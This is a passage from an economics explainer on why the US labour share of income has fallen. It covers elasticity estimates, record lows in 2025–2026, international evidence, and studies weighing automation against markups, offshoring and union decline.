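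The wider literature does not support them either. Gechert and colleagues collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies and found an average of 0.9, close enough to one to make Cobb–Douglas look reasonable. They then checked for publication bias, the tendency of researchers and journals to favour some results over others. Without such bias, the size of an estimate should be unrelated to its precision. The less precise estimates tended to be larger, which suggests that researchers with noisy data kept looking until they found a large positive number. Correcting for this reduces the average to 0.5.

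Gechert and colleagues get to 0.3, with an upper bound of 0.6, by also giving more weight to better methods. Two preferences are enough to produce that figure: comparing industries rather than countries, and using information on how firms choose their capital as well as their labour. They admit that judgements about best practice are subjective, but a reader who rejects both preferences still gets 0.5.

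Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate higher elasticities of 0.92 for the United States and 0.72 for eleven other industrialised countries taken together. Only the American estimate is precise enough to rule out an elasticity of one. Their method uses an approximation that is accurate when the elasticity is close to one, so it is not well suited to detecting a value like 0.3.

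Bontadini and colleagues used data for 12 countries, including the United States, Germany and the UK, and nine broad industries from manufacturing to the arts. They averaged the data over 1998–2007 and 2011–2019 to avoid the financial crisis, and compared how prices and cost shares had changed. They left out the information industry because software may replace people differently in the firms that make it. They find an elasticity of substitution of 0.54 between capital and labour, and of 0.39 between software and everything else a firm uses.

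The size of the effect depends heavily on which estimate is used. The table applies each one to the grain economy, where machines start with 40 per cent of income and become ten times cheaper relative to workers.

| Estimate | Elasticity of capital and labour | Capital share after the price fall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gechert and colleagues, simple average | 0.9 | 35% |
| Gechert and colleagues, corrected for publication bias | 0.5 | 17% |
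| Gechert and colleagues, best practice | 0.3 | 12% |
| Oberfield and Raval (2021) | 0.5 to 0.7 | 17% to 25% |
| Young (2025) | 0.4 to 0.5 | 14% to 17% |
| Autor and Kausik, United States | 0.92 | 36% |
| Bontadini and colleagues | 0.54 | 19% |

All the estimates are below one, so in every row machines earn a smaller share of income as they get cheaper. The figures for Oberfield and Raval and for Young are as reported by Jones and Tonetti.

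Estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour from industry data mix two responses. When the rent on machines falls, firms do more of the tasks that machines already do, and they also give machines some new ones. Jones and Tonetti conclude that the elasticity between tasks must be lower than the measured elasticity between capital and labour, so they set it at 0.3.

Bontadini and colleagues explain the difference with a video of someone dancing, which takes a dancer and some computer code. Even if software replaced the programmers completely, the labour share would fall only as far as more code could make up for less dancing.

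The estimates may also be too low. Firms usually have to reorganise before they benefit from a new technology, so the response in the data is smaller than the eventual one. National accounts also treat a subscription to an AI or cloud service as a purchase from another firm, not as capital, which hides part of the shift towards machines.

### What happens if software keeps getting cheaper

Bontadini and colleagues also split capital into three kinds (computing, other physical capital and other intangible capital) and estimated how firms' use of each kind, and of labour, responds to the prices of the others. With more than two inputs, a firm that gets cheaper software may also change its spending on buildings and training. They therefore use the Morishima elasticity, which allows for those adjustments when measuring how the relative use of two inputs responds to a change in the price of one.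 As before, a value below one means an input loses share relative to the other when it gets cheaper.

The figure for every pair was below one, ranging from 0.38 to 0.89. For labour against computing capital (computers, software and communications equipment), it is 0.59 when the price of computing changes. A 10 per cent fall in that price therefore raises firms' spending on staff relative to their spending on computing by about 4 per cent.

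They then projected the shares 40 years ahead. If prices go on changing as they did in 2011–2019, the labour share drifts down slightly because of trends in the data unrelated to prices. If the price of computing capital instead falls by 10 per cent a year, computing capital's share reaches zero within 30 years and the labour share rises. In a more extreme scenario, where computing capital gets 20 per cent cheaper each year and other intangible capital, such as business processes and brands, gets 10 per cent cheaper, both kinds of capital lose share and labour gains more than in the previous scenario.

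The zero should not be taken literally, since firms would not stop paying for computers. It arises because, in this type of equation, a steady fall in price takes a roughly fixed number of points off the share each year until nothing is left. Under the constant-elasticity rule, the share would keep shrinking without ever reaching zero. The price fall is also more than ten times as fast as anything in the data, where computing capital got only 0.6 per cent cheaper a year. And the elasticities imply that computing capital started at only about 4 per cent of costs, so even if its share fell to zero, the labour share could rise by no more than a few points.

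The bigger uncertainty is that all of these data predate current AI. The estimates describe firms that bought computers and software to work alongside people who made the decisions. Bontadini and colleagues acknowledge that if AI takes over tasks that have needed human judgement, the elasticities could rise above one, and cheaper AI would then lower the labour share. They also think AI could change how firms combine tasks, as Amazon did in retail, and no estimate from past prices can capture that.

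## How far has the labour share fallen?

John Maynard Keynes called the steadiness of the labour share "a bit of a miracle", as the economist Justin Wolfers recalls in his newsletter Platypus Economics. Around 1960 Nicholas Kaldor, a Cambridge economist of the next generation, drew up a short list of "stylised facts" that every growth theory had to explain. These were broad tendencies that hold over decades, though not in every year, and one was that wages and profits take roughly constant shares of income. He had the United States and Britain in mind, and the American figures were largely consistent with his claim for about forty years.

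### The American record

The main US series, the labour share of nonfarm business, peaked at 66.2 per cent in the last quarter of 1960, according to Phillips's *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026). *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, describes a share that hovered around 63 per cent through the late twentieth century and then began a long decline in the early 2000s.

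| Period | US labour share |
| --- | --- |
| 1980s, average | 62.4% |
| 1990s, average | 61.7% |
| First quarter of 2000 | 63.9% |
| 2017 | about 56.2% |
| Since the start of 2020, average | 55.5% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 53.7% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 52.8% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 52.7% |

The averages come from S&P Global (2026). *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) provides the figure for 2000, taken from a page that the statisticians published in 2017 and may have revised since. The 2017 value follows from the published index. The last three rows are the figures as the Bureau of Labor Statistics released them in June, September and December 2026.

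The labour share has fallen about 9 points from its 1990s average and 11 from early 2000, when the dot-com boom had pushed pay unusually high. Either way, more than half of the fall had happened by 2017, five years before the release of ChatGPT.

Before 2000 the labour share moved in a regular cycle. It rose in recessions, because output drops before firms cut staff or pay, fell in recoveries, and rose again late in expansions, when workers became hard to find. After the recessions of 2001 and 2008 it fell more steeply than before and never properly rebounded. A June 2026 post on Liberty Street Economics finds that the years after the pandemic look more like the older pattern, with a jump in 2020, a modest decline and then a flat stretch that left the share 1.6 points below its pre-pandemic level. If so, a longer expansion could still raise the share. But it hit a new low in each of the next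 two data releases, so the flat stretch may already be over.

### The record lows of 2025 and 2026

The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts the labour share at 52.7 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Employees' pay is on course to be less than half of gross domestic income for 2026 as a whole, which would make 2026 the only such year since 1929, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026).

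A record low set by a tenth of a point means little, because the first estimates are revised by more than that. In January 2026 Fortune (2026) reported a record low of 53.8 per cent for the third quarter of 2025. In May Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, reported 54.1 per cent for the first quarter of 2026, also as a record low. Both reports were right when they appeared, so the statisticians must have raised the 2025 figure between January and May.

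In June the Bureau of Labor Statistics revised its estimate of the labour share from 54.1 to 53.7 per cent. Newer data had lowered the estimated annual growth rate of hourly pay from 6.3 to 3.7 per cent for the last quarter of 2025, and from 3.1 to 2.1 per cent for the first quarter of 2026. Together these changes took almost 1 per cent off the pay bill. Output was also revised down slightly, so the estimated share fell by only 0.4 points. The gap between 52.8 and 52.7 in the table does not measure the change between the second and third quarters, because the second-quarter data have been revised since September.

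The recent fall is large enough to survive revisions of this size, and simple arithmetic breaks it into parts. econjared's *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, a post by the economist Jared Bernstein, gives the rule:

change in labour share ≈ growth in hourly pay − growth in output per hour − growth in prices

These are the prices producers receive for their output, which can move differently from shop prices. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' September tables give all three terms for the business sector, which adds farms to the sector covered by the main series.

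| Business sector | Hourly pay | Output per hour | Output prices | Labour share (per cent change) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Year to second quarter of 2025 | +4.3% | +2.1% | +2.0% | about 0 |
| Year to second quarter of 2026 | +3.5% | +2.1% | +4.7% | about −3.3% |

Output per hour grew at the same pace in both years. The labour share fell in the second year because prices rose faster and pay rose more slowly. Almost half of that fall came in the second quarter of 2026, when output prices rose at an annual rate of 7.4 per cent and hourly pay at 2.4 per cent. Workers' pay bought slightly less at the end of the second year than at the start.

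If the 2026 lows in the labour share came from AI taking over work on a large scale, we would expect growth in output per hour to speed up, and through mid-2026 it had not. In the third quarter it did, with output per hour rising at an annual rate of 4.9 per cent and hourly pay at 2.8 per cent. But that is only one quarter, and the 4.9 per cent was revised up from a first estimate of 3.6.

### Profits, and what the missing points are worth

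Profits have risen as the labour share has fallen. After-tax corporate profits were 12.2 per cent of GDP in the third quarter of 2026, up from 10.7 per cent at the end of 2024 and 5.8 per cent in 2000, according to Baker (2026), in *Surprise! Profit Share Hits Another Record High*. EconoTimes' *Corporate Earnings Rise to 13.37% of U.S. GDP* (2026) uses an apparently broader measure, which gives a higher share. By that measure, profits grew by 23 per cent in a year to $4.42 trillion, while GDP grew by 6 per cent before adjusting for inflation.

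The comparison with 2000 flatters the rise. Profits were low that year for the same reason that the labour share was high. The federal corporate tax rate also fell from 35 to 21 per cent in 2018, and that lifts after-tax profit without taking anything from pay. The rise is still too broad and too large for these two points to explain away. Baker gives increases between 2019 and the second quarter of 2026 for several industries:

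| Industry | Rise in profits, 2019 to second quarter of 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Fossil fuels | 590% |
| Computers and electronic products | 303% |
| Chemicals, largely drugs | 292% |
| Information | 270% |
| Food processing | 47.5% |
| GDP before inflation, for comparison | 53.5% |

Two of the industries near the top sell goods or services that AI companies buy or make. The top industry sells oil and gas, which fits a year in which prices rose faster than pay.

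Platypus Economics estimates how much workers would gain if the labour share went back up. It puts the economy's income at about $30 trillion a year, so each percentage point is worth $300 billion, or nearly $2,000 per worker. Wolfers assumes a fall of 5 points, which he considers conservative, and gets $10,000 per worker per year.

The main series covers only about 76 per cent of GDP, so one percentage point in it is worth roughly $1,450 a year per worker, averaged over everyone with a job. A return to the 2017 share would be worth about $5,000 a year per worker, and a return to the 1990s average about $13,000.

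These calculations assume that the economy would have produced the same income if workers had received more of it, which nobody can check. Part of the gap may also come from how income is reported, because about a third of the measured fall could be business owners reporting their own pay as profit to save tax. Wolfers adds that the average worker is better off than thirty years ago, because workers now receive a smaller share of a much larger total income.

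#### A series that shows no long fall

Baker argues that the labour share has not trended downward since the 1940s. He measures labour's share of corporate value added after subtracting depreciation, which was 67.7 per cent in 1947 and 67.8 per cent in 2023. The share rose in the 1960s and 1970s, stayed high through the 1990s and then fell back to about its 1947 level.

The measured fall depends heavily on the starting year. By 2023, the net corporate share was below its 1990s level but no lower than in 1947. Baker's series is net of depreciation, so it is probably the better guide to what owners gained, but it ends before the drop of 2025 and 2026. Wolfers calculated his own version of the headline figure net of depreciation and got 64.3 per cent, which is also low by historical standards. Depreciation therefore explains only part of the decline in the gross figure.

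### Did it fall everywhere?

For some years economists thought the labour share was falling worldwide. Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman collected data on corporations around the world for *The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (2014). The labour share fell in 42 of the 59 countries with at least 15 years of data between 1975 and 2012, and the global share fell by about 5 percentage points.

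Germán Gutiérrez and Sophie Piton disputed this in *Revisiting the Global Decline of the (Non-housing) Labor Share* (2020). American statisticians leave nearly all housing and all the self-employed out of the corporate sector, whereas many other countries include a lot of both. Because housing lowers the labour share, rents that grow faster than the rest of the economy pull the measured figure down even if employers change nothing. After adjusting the figures to a common definition, Gutiérrez and Piton found that the share held steady in every major economy except the United States, where it fell.

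Autor and Kausik find a similar result with later data. In the eleven other industrialised countries they study, the labour share rose slightly on average between 1995 and 2021. Firms in those countries bought much the same computers and software as American firms did, which makes it hard to explain the American fall by technology alone.

The International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, estimates in its *World Employment and Social Outlook: May 2025 Update* that the global labour share fell from 53.0 per cent of GDP in 2014 to 52.4 per cent in 2024, with the largest declines in Africa and the Americas. The figures cover both rich and poor countries and include an estimate of the earnings of the self-employed. The organisation calculates that workers would have earned about $1 trillion more in 2024, or $290 each, if the share had stayed at 53.0 per cent.

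| Evidence | Countries | Period | Labour share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Karabarbounis and Neiman | 59, corporations | 1975–2012 | Fell in 42 |
| Gutiérrez and Piton | Major economies, without housing | To the mid-2010s | Fell in the US, held elsewhere |
| Autor and Kausik | Eleven rich countries besides the US | 1995–2021 | Rose slightly on average |
| International Labour Organization | World | 2014–2024 | Fell 0.6 points |

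For rich countries, I put the most weight on the middle two rows because they compare like with like. In those rows, the American decline looks like an exception. None of the four rows extends to 2026, so they don't show whether other countries have had a drop similar to the latest American one.

### Britain between 1780 and 1900

The steady shares Kaldor described followed an earlier swing. In *Engels' Pause* (2009), the economic historian Robert Allen compared British output and wages during the Industrial Revolution. The title refers to Friedrich Engels, who in 1845 described how badly English factory workers lived while industry boomed.

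| Period | Output per worker | Real wage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1780–1840 | +46% | +12% |
| 1840–1900 | +90% | +123% |

If the prices of what workers bought had moved with the prices of what they made, these figures would imply that the labour share fell by almost a quarter in the first sixty years and recovered more than half of that loss in the next sixty. A share of 60 per cent would have fallen to 46 and then risen to 54. The assumption about prices is crude, so the estimates show the pattern of fall and recovery but not its exact size. The profit share rose as the shares of labour and land fell. Allen finds that the rate of profit doubled between 1800 and 1840.

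His explanation uses the low elasticity of substitution from the last section. New technology let each worker produce more, but only with more machines, mills and canals. Capital was scarce, and because firms could not easily do without it, its owners took a growing share of income. They saved and invested much of this income, which on his account eventually reversed the fall in labour's share. By the middle of the century the stock of capital had caught up with the technology, and wages began to grow at least as fast as output.

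Not everyone accepts the wage figures. In Gregory Clark's alternative index, real wages rise faster in the early nineteenth century, which makes the pause shorter and less marked. Allen replied that Clark's figures understated the cost of living in those decades. Much of the dispute is over what working families paid for things like bread and rent, and the surviving records of those prices are patchy.

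## Why did the labour share fall, and how much was automation?

Economists have proposed many causes for the fall in the American labour share. Grossman and Oberfield (2022), in *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share*, found more than 12,000 books and papers from a single decade that mention both "labor share" and "decline". The effects reported in the main studies add up to three or four times the actual fall.

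Almost all of the fall in the US labour share happened within industries, so the move from factories to services explains little of it. In *Perspectives on the Labor Share*, Karabarbounis (2023) compared the average for 1987–2003 with the average for 2005–2021 and found a lower labour share in 16 of 20 American industries. It fell by about 12 percentage points in manufacturing and 14 in wholesale trade, and by 5 or 6 in health care and education.

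### How much is accounting?

Part of the fall comes from a change in what statisticians count as output. The Bureau of Economic Analysis used to treat a firm's spending on software and research as a running cost, like electricity, but now treats it as investment. Suppose the example firm, which pays its staff 360 out of a value added of 600, spends 50 of its 400 of outside purchases on software. The new rule no longer deducts that 50, so value added rises to 650 and the labour share falls from 60 to 55.4 per cent, though nobody's pay has changed.

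Koh, Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Zheng (2020) recalculated the American labour share under the old rule and found that the current figure was still low, but within the range of the last century. The rule matters more each decade because firms invest more in software and research. By their calculation, reported by the World Economic Forum (2016), such products grew from 8 per cent of American investment in 1947 to 26 per cent in 2013.

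The change in the rule explains the slow drift before 2000 better than the drop since. *Understanding the Transatlantic Divide in Labor Income Shares* (Bergholt, Furlanetto and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Norway's central bank, repeats its analysis with a series adjusted in this way. The adjusted share rises by about 4 per cent between 1961 and 2000, then falls by 5.2 per cent by 2021, which is as large as the recent fall in the paper's main series. Karabarbounis also defends the new rule, on the grounds that software earns money for years after a firm buys it and that money goes to the firm's owners.

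Matthew Rognlie (2015) argued for leaving housing out of the calculation, because the return on owner-occupied homes goes mostly to workers. Karabarbounis finds that doing so reduces the fall in the labour share since 1946 from 6.5 percentage points to 4.5. Since 1996, though, the labour share excluding housing has fallen slightly faster than the share including it. Subtracting depreciation, Rognlie's other correction, puts the corporate labour share back within its historical range.

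Tax planning can make the fall in the labour share look larger or smaller than it was. Changes in the tax code encouraged business owners to report their pay as profit, and firms with high labour shares to leave the corporate sector and become partnerships. Matthew Smith and co-authors estimate that reclassified pay lowered the corporate labour share by 1.6 points, about a quarter of its fall between the 1980s and the 2010s. Multinationals book some of their American profits in low-tax countries, which understates the capital share. Fatih Guvenen and co-authors moved those profits back and found that the labour share fell by almost one point more between 1987 and 2008 than the unadjusted figures show. Neiman points out that the share also fell within the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, where housing and owners' pay hardly matter.

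### Six explanations and what each predicts

The rest of the fall needs an economic cause. The example firm, with 360 of pay, 100 of equipment rental and 140 of profit, helps to sort the candidates. Its labour share is the product of two fractions:

labour share = labour's part of costs × (1 − profit share)

In the example this is 78 per cent times 77 per cent, or 60 per cent. Cheaper or more capable machines reduce the first fraction, and higher markups reduce the second.

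| Explanation | Who gains the lost income | What it predicts that the others do not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cheaper capital goods | Owners of machines | The share falls most where machines became cheapest, which requires an elasticity of substitution above one |
| Offshoring | Owners at home, who keep the work that needs few people | The share falls most in industries that buy parts and services abroad |
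| Growth of very large firms | Owners of those firms | The typical firm's labour share need not fall |
| Rising markups | Shareholders | The income share of machines falls too |
| Weaker worker power | Shareholders | The share falls after unions or labour laws weaken, even if technology stays the same |
| Automation | Owners of machines | The share falls most where work is routine, whatever the elasticity |

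#### Cheaper capital goods

Karabarbounis and Neiman (2014) found that the labour share fell most in countries where the price of investment goods fell most relative to consumer goods. From this pattern they estimated an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour of 1.25. At that elasticity, the fall of roughly 25 per cent in the relative price explains about half of the worldwide fall in the labour share.

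The effect of cheaper machines on the labour share depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. If machines become 25 per cent cheaper relative to workers, a labour share of 60 per cent falls by nearly 2 points with an elasticity of 1.25 and rises by more than 3 points with an elasticity of 0.5. Most estimates of the elasticity are below one, and investment goods were also getting cheaper between the 1950s and the 1970s, when the labour share held steady.

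Karabarbounis still prefers a high elasticity and supports it with an example. One firm uses only workers and a rival uses only machines, so neither can substitute one for the other. If machines improve, the rival takes customers from the first firm, and the industry's labour share falls as if the elasticity were above one. Estimates from single firms miss this switching. The argument is sound, but it shows only that the elasticity for the whole economy could be high.

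#### Offshoring

Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin found that between 1993 and 2010 the labour share fell more in American industries where imports had grown more. David Autor and co-authors later tested imports from China alone and found no such link within manufacturing.

The type of import may explain the difference. If Chinese toys displace American ones, an American toymaker's workers and owners both lose income. If the toymaker instead moves assembly abroad but keeps the design work and the machines, the lost income is mostly wages. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, find this distinction in the data. Industries that bought more parts and services abroad shifted more work away from their own workers, while imports of finished Chinese goods made no difference.

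Trade theory also predicts that opening to trade raises the labour share in countries with many workers and little capital, but Karabarbounis reports that it fell in China, India and Mexico. Offshoring may well have contributed to the fall in some American industries, but it cannot easily explain a fall in the labour share of American health care.

#### Very large firms

Autor and co-authors (2020) found that in industries where sales became more concentrated in a few firms, productivity and patenting grew faster and the labour share fell further. Matthias Kehrig and Nicolas Vincent followed American factories from 1967 to 2012. The labour share rose at the median plant, but production moved towards plants with low labour shares, and their labour shares fell further as they grew.

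In a simple example, two factories each have value added of 100. The first pays 70 per cent of it to workers and the second pays 50 per cent, so their combined labour share is 60 per cent. If the first factory's value added falls to 60 and its labour share rises to 72 per cent, while the second's value added grows to 140 and its labour share falls to 45 per cent, the combined share falls to 53 per cent. A cause that affected all firms equally, such as a general fall in the price of machines, would not produce this pattern.

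In the model in *Not a Typical Firm*, the labour share falls because large firms respond to cheaper capital by automating more tasks, while the median firm keeps using a labour-intensive method. In that model, a shift in sales towards firms with high markups explains little of the fall in manufacturing's labour share between 1982 and 2012, but a good deal of the fall in retail's. An OECD working paper, *Labour share developments over the past two decades*, also favours technology over weak competition as the explanation. In countries where the share fell, the firms with low labour shares at the technological frontier were mostly new arrivals, not established leaders reducing their workers' share.

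#### Markups

In *Declining Labor and Capital Shares* (2020), Simcha Barkai tried to separate profit from the cost of using capital. He estimated the rental price of capital from depreciation and the return that investors required. That return fell sharply after the early 1980s, and firms did not add enough capital to make up for it. The capital share, excluding profit, therefore fell by 22 per cent between 1984 and 2014, and profit's share of value added rose by 13.5 percentage points. On his estimates, markups rose from 2 to 19 per cent.

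A rise of that size explains more than the whole fall. If labour's share of costs had stayed the same, the rise would have reduced the labour share from its 1980s average of 62 per cent to about 53 per cent, but the official figure was about 56 per cent in 2017.

Interest rates drive Barkai's result, and this is its main weakness. Karabarbounis and Neiman (2019) point out that real interest rates jumped around 1980. Barkai's calculation gives a profit share that was higher before the jump than in recent years and then collapsed, and nothing known about competition at the time would explain such a swing.

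Jan De Loecker, Jan Eeckhout and Gabriel Unger (2020) used company accounts instead and found that the average markup rose from 21 per cent in 1980 to 61 per cent in 2016. They left out spending on marketing and management, and when James Traina included it, he found a much smaller rise. Karabarbounis accepts that markups have gone up, but he thinks the 2020 estimate is too large to make economic sense.

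#### Worker power

Union membership among American private-sector workers fell from about a third in the 1950s to 6 per cent in 2019. Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers (2020) argue that workers lost the power to claim part of their employers' profits. Across states and industries, they find that the labour share is lower where workers earn a smaller premium over what they could get elsewhere.

Henry Farber and co-authors have stronger evidence that unions themselves matter. They used two outside events that raised membership, the 1935 law that protected union organising and the wartime board that promoted unions in firms with defence contracts. States where these events raised membership more also had higher labour shares.

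At the height of union power, union members earned 15 to 25 per cent more than similar non-union workers. If the premium was 20 per cent and came entirely out of profits, the drop in membership would have lowered total pay by roughly 5 per cent, or 3 points of the labour share. The effect would be larger if non-union firms had also raised pay to keep unions out.

The timing fits less well, because union membership began its steep decline in the mid-1970s, about 25 years before the labour share did. Karabarbounis notes that the share also fell in Austria, Belgium and Scandinavia, where collective bargaining still covers most employees. Several studies find that employers have become less dominant in American local labour markets since the 1980s, which should have helped workers. In support of the bargaining-power explanation, econjared points out that the share has lately fallen even with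 low unemployment, when workers should be able to ask for more.

The union explanation can also conflict with the cheap-machine explanation, which requires an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above one. If a union sets the wage and the firm then chooses how many people to hire, a weaker union lowers the labour share only when that elasticity is below one.

### Reading automation from the wage bill

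Firms do not report which tasks they have automated, so Acemoglu and Restrepo infer automation from what is left after removing other influences on the wage bill, the total that employers pay their staff. The wage bill per head of population equals GDP per head times the labour share.

They first remove the effect of growth. If GDP per head rises by 2 per cent and nothing else changes, the wage bill also rises by 2 per cent. They then remove the effect of changes in the mix of industries. Mining pays about a third of its value added to workers and health care about nine-tenths, so a shift of spending from mining to health care raises the wage bill even if neither industry changes how it works.

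Acemoglu and Restrepo then remove the effect of prices. When the elasticity of substitution is below one, labour's share rises a little if wages, adjusted for workers' productivity, grow faster than machine rents. They calculate this effect with an elasticity of 0.8 and report that other reasonable values change the results little.

They attribute the rest of the change in an industry's labour share to a change in who does the tasks. Suppose an industry's labour share drops from 60 to 57 per cent, a fall of 5 per cent, while wages rise by 10 per cent relative to machine rents after allowing for productivity. Prices alone would have raised the share by 0.8 per cent (0.2 × 0.4 × 10), so the remaining change is a fall of 5.8 per cent. They attribute this fall to machines taking over tasks, which they call displacement.

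If an industry's labour share rises by more than prices explain, they attribute the excess to new tasks for people and call it reinstatement. They use five-year averages to smooth out errors, and they assume that no industry loses and gains tasks at the same time. If an industry does both, the gains and losses partly cancel and the method understates both.

#### New tasks

New tasks kept two centuries of automation from reducing the labour share to almost nothing. Factories needed machinists, engineers and clerks, and computers later created work in programming, database design and computer security. About half of the growth in American employment between 1980 and 2015 was in occupations whose job titles or tasks had changed.

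Nineteenth-century American farming shows both forces at work. Horse-drawn reapers and harvesters replaced hand labour, and the labour share in agriculture fell from 33 to 17 per cent between about 1850 and 1870. But industry, which paid out more of its income to workers, was growing, and its labour share rose from 47 per cent in 1850 to 55 per cent by 1890. Demand for labour grew in the economy as a whole.

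Acemoglu and Restrepo find a similar balance after the Second World War, and then a loss of balance.

| Growth per year, per cent | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wage bill per head | 2.5 | 1.33 |
| GDP per head | 2.4 | 1.54 |
| Tasks lost to machines (displacement) | −0.48 | −0.70 |
| New tasks for people (reinstatement) | +0.47 | +0.35 |
| Net change in tasks | about 0 | −0.35 |

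Industry mix and prices had small effects in both periods. There was plenty of automation in the first period, but new tasks offset almost all of its effect on labour demand. In the second, machines took over workers' tasks faster and new tasks arrived more slowly. The faster displacement accounted for about two-thirds of the change in the balance between the two, and the slower arrival of new tasks for one-third. In manufacturing, displacement reduced labour demand by 1.1 per cent a year in the second period, or about 30 per cent over the thirty years.

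Slower economic growth did more than automation to hold back total pay. Annual growth in the wage bill dropped by about 1.2 percentage points, and slower growth of GDP per head accounts for almost 0.9 of that. But slower growth does not by itself change how income is divided between labour and capital. The main cause of the fall in the labour share is the net loss of tasks, which at 10 per cent over thirty years is larger than the fall itself.

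The productivity slowdown is a problem for the automation account, because machines that take over work should raise productivity. Acemoglu and Restrepo reply that some recent automation has been "so-so", meaning that the machine is barely cheaper than the person it replaces, as with automated customer service. Such automation adds little to output but still takes a significant number of tasks from workers.

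### Is the remainder automation?

Some of the remainder is clearly automation. Between 1987 and 2017, it was more negative in industries that adopted more robots or started with more routine jobs, and in manufacturing industries whose firms used more automated equipment. It was more positive in industries where new occupations and job titles were common. These links hold when Acemoglu and Restrepo control for Chinese imports and offshoring.

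Studies of robots support the same reading. Danish firms that bought robots saw their sales grow faster than their wage bills. French firms that bought robots hired more people but paid workers a smaller share of revenue. In German districts whose industries used more robots, total employment held up, but the labour share fell relative to other districts.

This evidence shows that industries with more automation had larger falls in their labour shares, but not that automation explains the whole remainder, because a rise in markups would produce the same remainder. Suppose the example firm loses a competitor and raises its prices, so that its value added rises from 600 to 640 with the same staff doing the same tasks for the same pay. Its labour share falls from 60 to about 56 per cent, and the method would count the fall as work taken over by machines.

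Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledge the problem and leave it to later work. An increase in employers' power to hold down wages could distort the result in the same way, but ordinary wage bargaining would not, as long as firms still choose how many people to hire at the agreed wage.

The error in this estimate of automation's effect could be as large as the estimate itself. The rise in profits that Barkai finds would cut the labour share by about 14 per cent over thirty years, which is more than the remainder of about 10 per cent attributed to automation. If he is right, none of the fall is left to attribute to automation. But the error could also go the other way, with automation mistaken for rising markups. De Loecker and his co-authors infer markups by assuming that large and small firms in an industry have the same technology. If large firms automated more, the calculation would show rising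 markups at those firms even if no firm had changed its markup.

#### Attempts to separate machines from profits

Bazot and Guerreiro (2025), in *A decomposition of the labor share decline in the US business sector*, use one model that allows for both machines taking over tasks and a shift of income above the competitive level from workers to owners. They find that these two forces drove the fall over the past three decades, and that ordinary substitution between labour and capital had no lasting effect.

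Bergholt and colleagues estimate how much automation, markups and workers' bargaining power each contributed to the long-run change in the labour share. They distinguish these causes by how output, pay, employment and profits move together in annual data from 1960 to 2023. Automation should raise output while lowering both employment and wages. A rise in markups should raise profits while lowering output. Stronger bargaining by workers should raise wages and lower employment.

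| Change in the labour share, per cent | United States, 2001–2022 | Germany, France, Italy and Spain, 1981–2000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total | −4.85 | −10.22 |
| Labour-saving technology, including offshoring | −6.47 | −2.75 |
| Markups | −0.65 | −1.10 |
| Bargaining power and labour supply | +1.18 | −7.27 |
| Technology that makes capital more productive | +1.09 | +0.90 |

In the American column, labour-saving technology accounts for more than the whole fall in the labour share, and markups account for little. To separate the effects of automation and trade, Bergholt and colleagues added data on automation patents and imports. For 2001–2014, they attribute 5.0 of a 6.2 per cent fall to automation and 0.7 to globalisation. The labour share fell earlier in the four European countries, where weaker bargaining and a growing workforce explain most of the fall.

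The label "labour-saving" covers anything that raises output while lowering employment and wages, so the result is less direct evidence about automation than it appears. The share of Americans in work fell after 2000 partly because young people and middle-aged men left the labour force, and some may have done so for reasons unrelated to automation. By the same method, labour-saving technology slightly raised the labour share in Europe after 2001, although European firms could buy the same robots and software. Either institutions change how automation affects pay, or the method is partly measuring something else.

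Automation is still the best-supported single cause of the fall in the American labour share since 2000. Bergholt and colleagues find that it was the main force, and Bazot and Guerreiro find that it was one of the two main forces. The robot studies also find its effect directly. The evidence does not support a precise figure for how much of the fall automation caused.

### Can the explanations be added together?

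The published estimates cannot be added together. Karabarbounis and Neiman estimate that cheaper capital goods explain about half of the global fall, and Barkai attributes most of the American fall to rising concentration. An OECD paper, *Capital's Grabbing Hand*, attributes up to 80 per cent of the fall within industries to productivity growth and added capital. Andrew Glover and Jacob Short attribute 59 per cent of the American fall since 1980 to ageing, arguing that older workers change jobs less and so have less leverage over pay.

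Grossman and Oberfield give two reasons for the excess. The first is that many studies measure different effects of one cause. If cheaper computing lets a retailer automate its warehouses, outgrow its rivals and then raise its margins, researchers studying automation, concentration and markups would each count the same lost wages. The second is that researchers who want to explain a fall look for forces that lower the labour share, and may drop the ones that raise it.

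Comparisons between industries are also a poor guide to the national labour share. Suppose new tools make the workers in one industry 10 per cent more productive. The industry needs fewer people for each unit of output and pays them the going wage, so its labour share falls if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is below one. If the same thing happens in every industry, the going wage rises until the national labour share returns to its original level. Comparing industries misses this wage rise because it is common to all of them.

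One of the largest estimates comes from Autor and Anna Salomons (2018), who compared industries in 19 rich countries and attributed a fall of about 7 points in the labour share since 1970 to automation, which they measured by productivity growth. Grossman and Oberfield calculate that the link Autor and Salomons found between productivity growth and the labour share would be about as strong if all technical progress had simply made workers more productive. In that case the national labour share would not have changed.

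The contributions in a single decomposition can be added, because they have to sum to the observed change. Their accuracy depends on the rule that assigns income to each cause, and the rules differ most over profits earned with new technology. Karabarbounis thinks the most plausible causes are technological and worked partly through cheaper capital and partly through changes in product markets, though he does not claim that most economists agree. Grossman and Oberfield suggest that technology and market power might well both be responsible. If a retailer's automated warehouses let it drive out competitors, for example, the narrow measure of automation includes the warehouse jobs but not the higher margins that followed.

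## How much do companies pay for AI compared with their staff?

Economists have trouble distinguishing the income earned by machines from profits. Comparing what a single firm spends on two inputs avoids part of this problem, because the firm's markup cancels out. Suppose the example firm, which pays its staff 360, also spends 36 on AI. If it has bought each input up to the point where the last dollar brings in a dollar, 1 per cent more AI adds a tenth as much output as 1 per cent more labour. If it spent the same amount on each, a small percentage increase in either would add the same output.

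### AI developers

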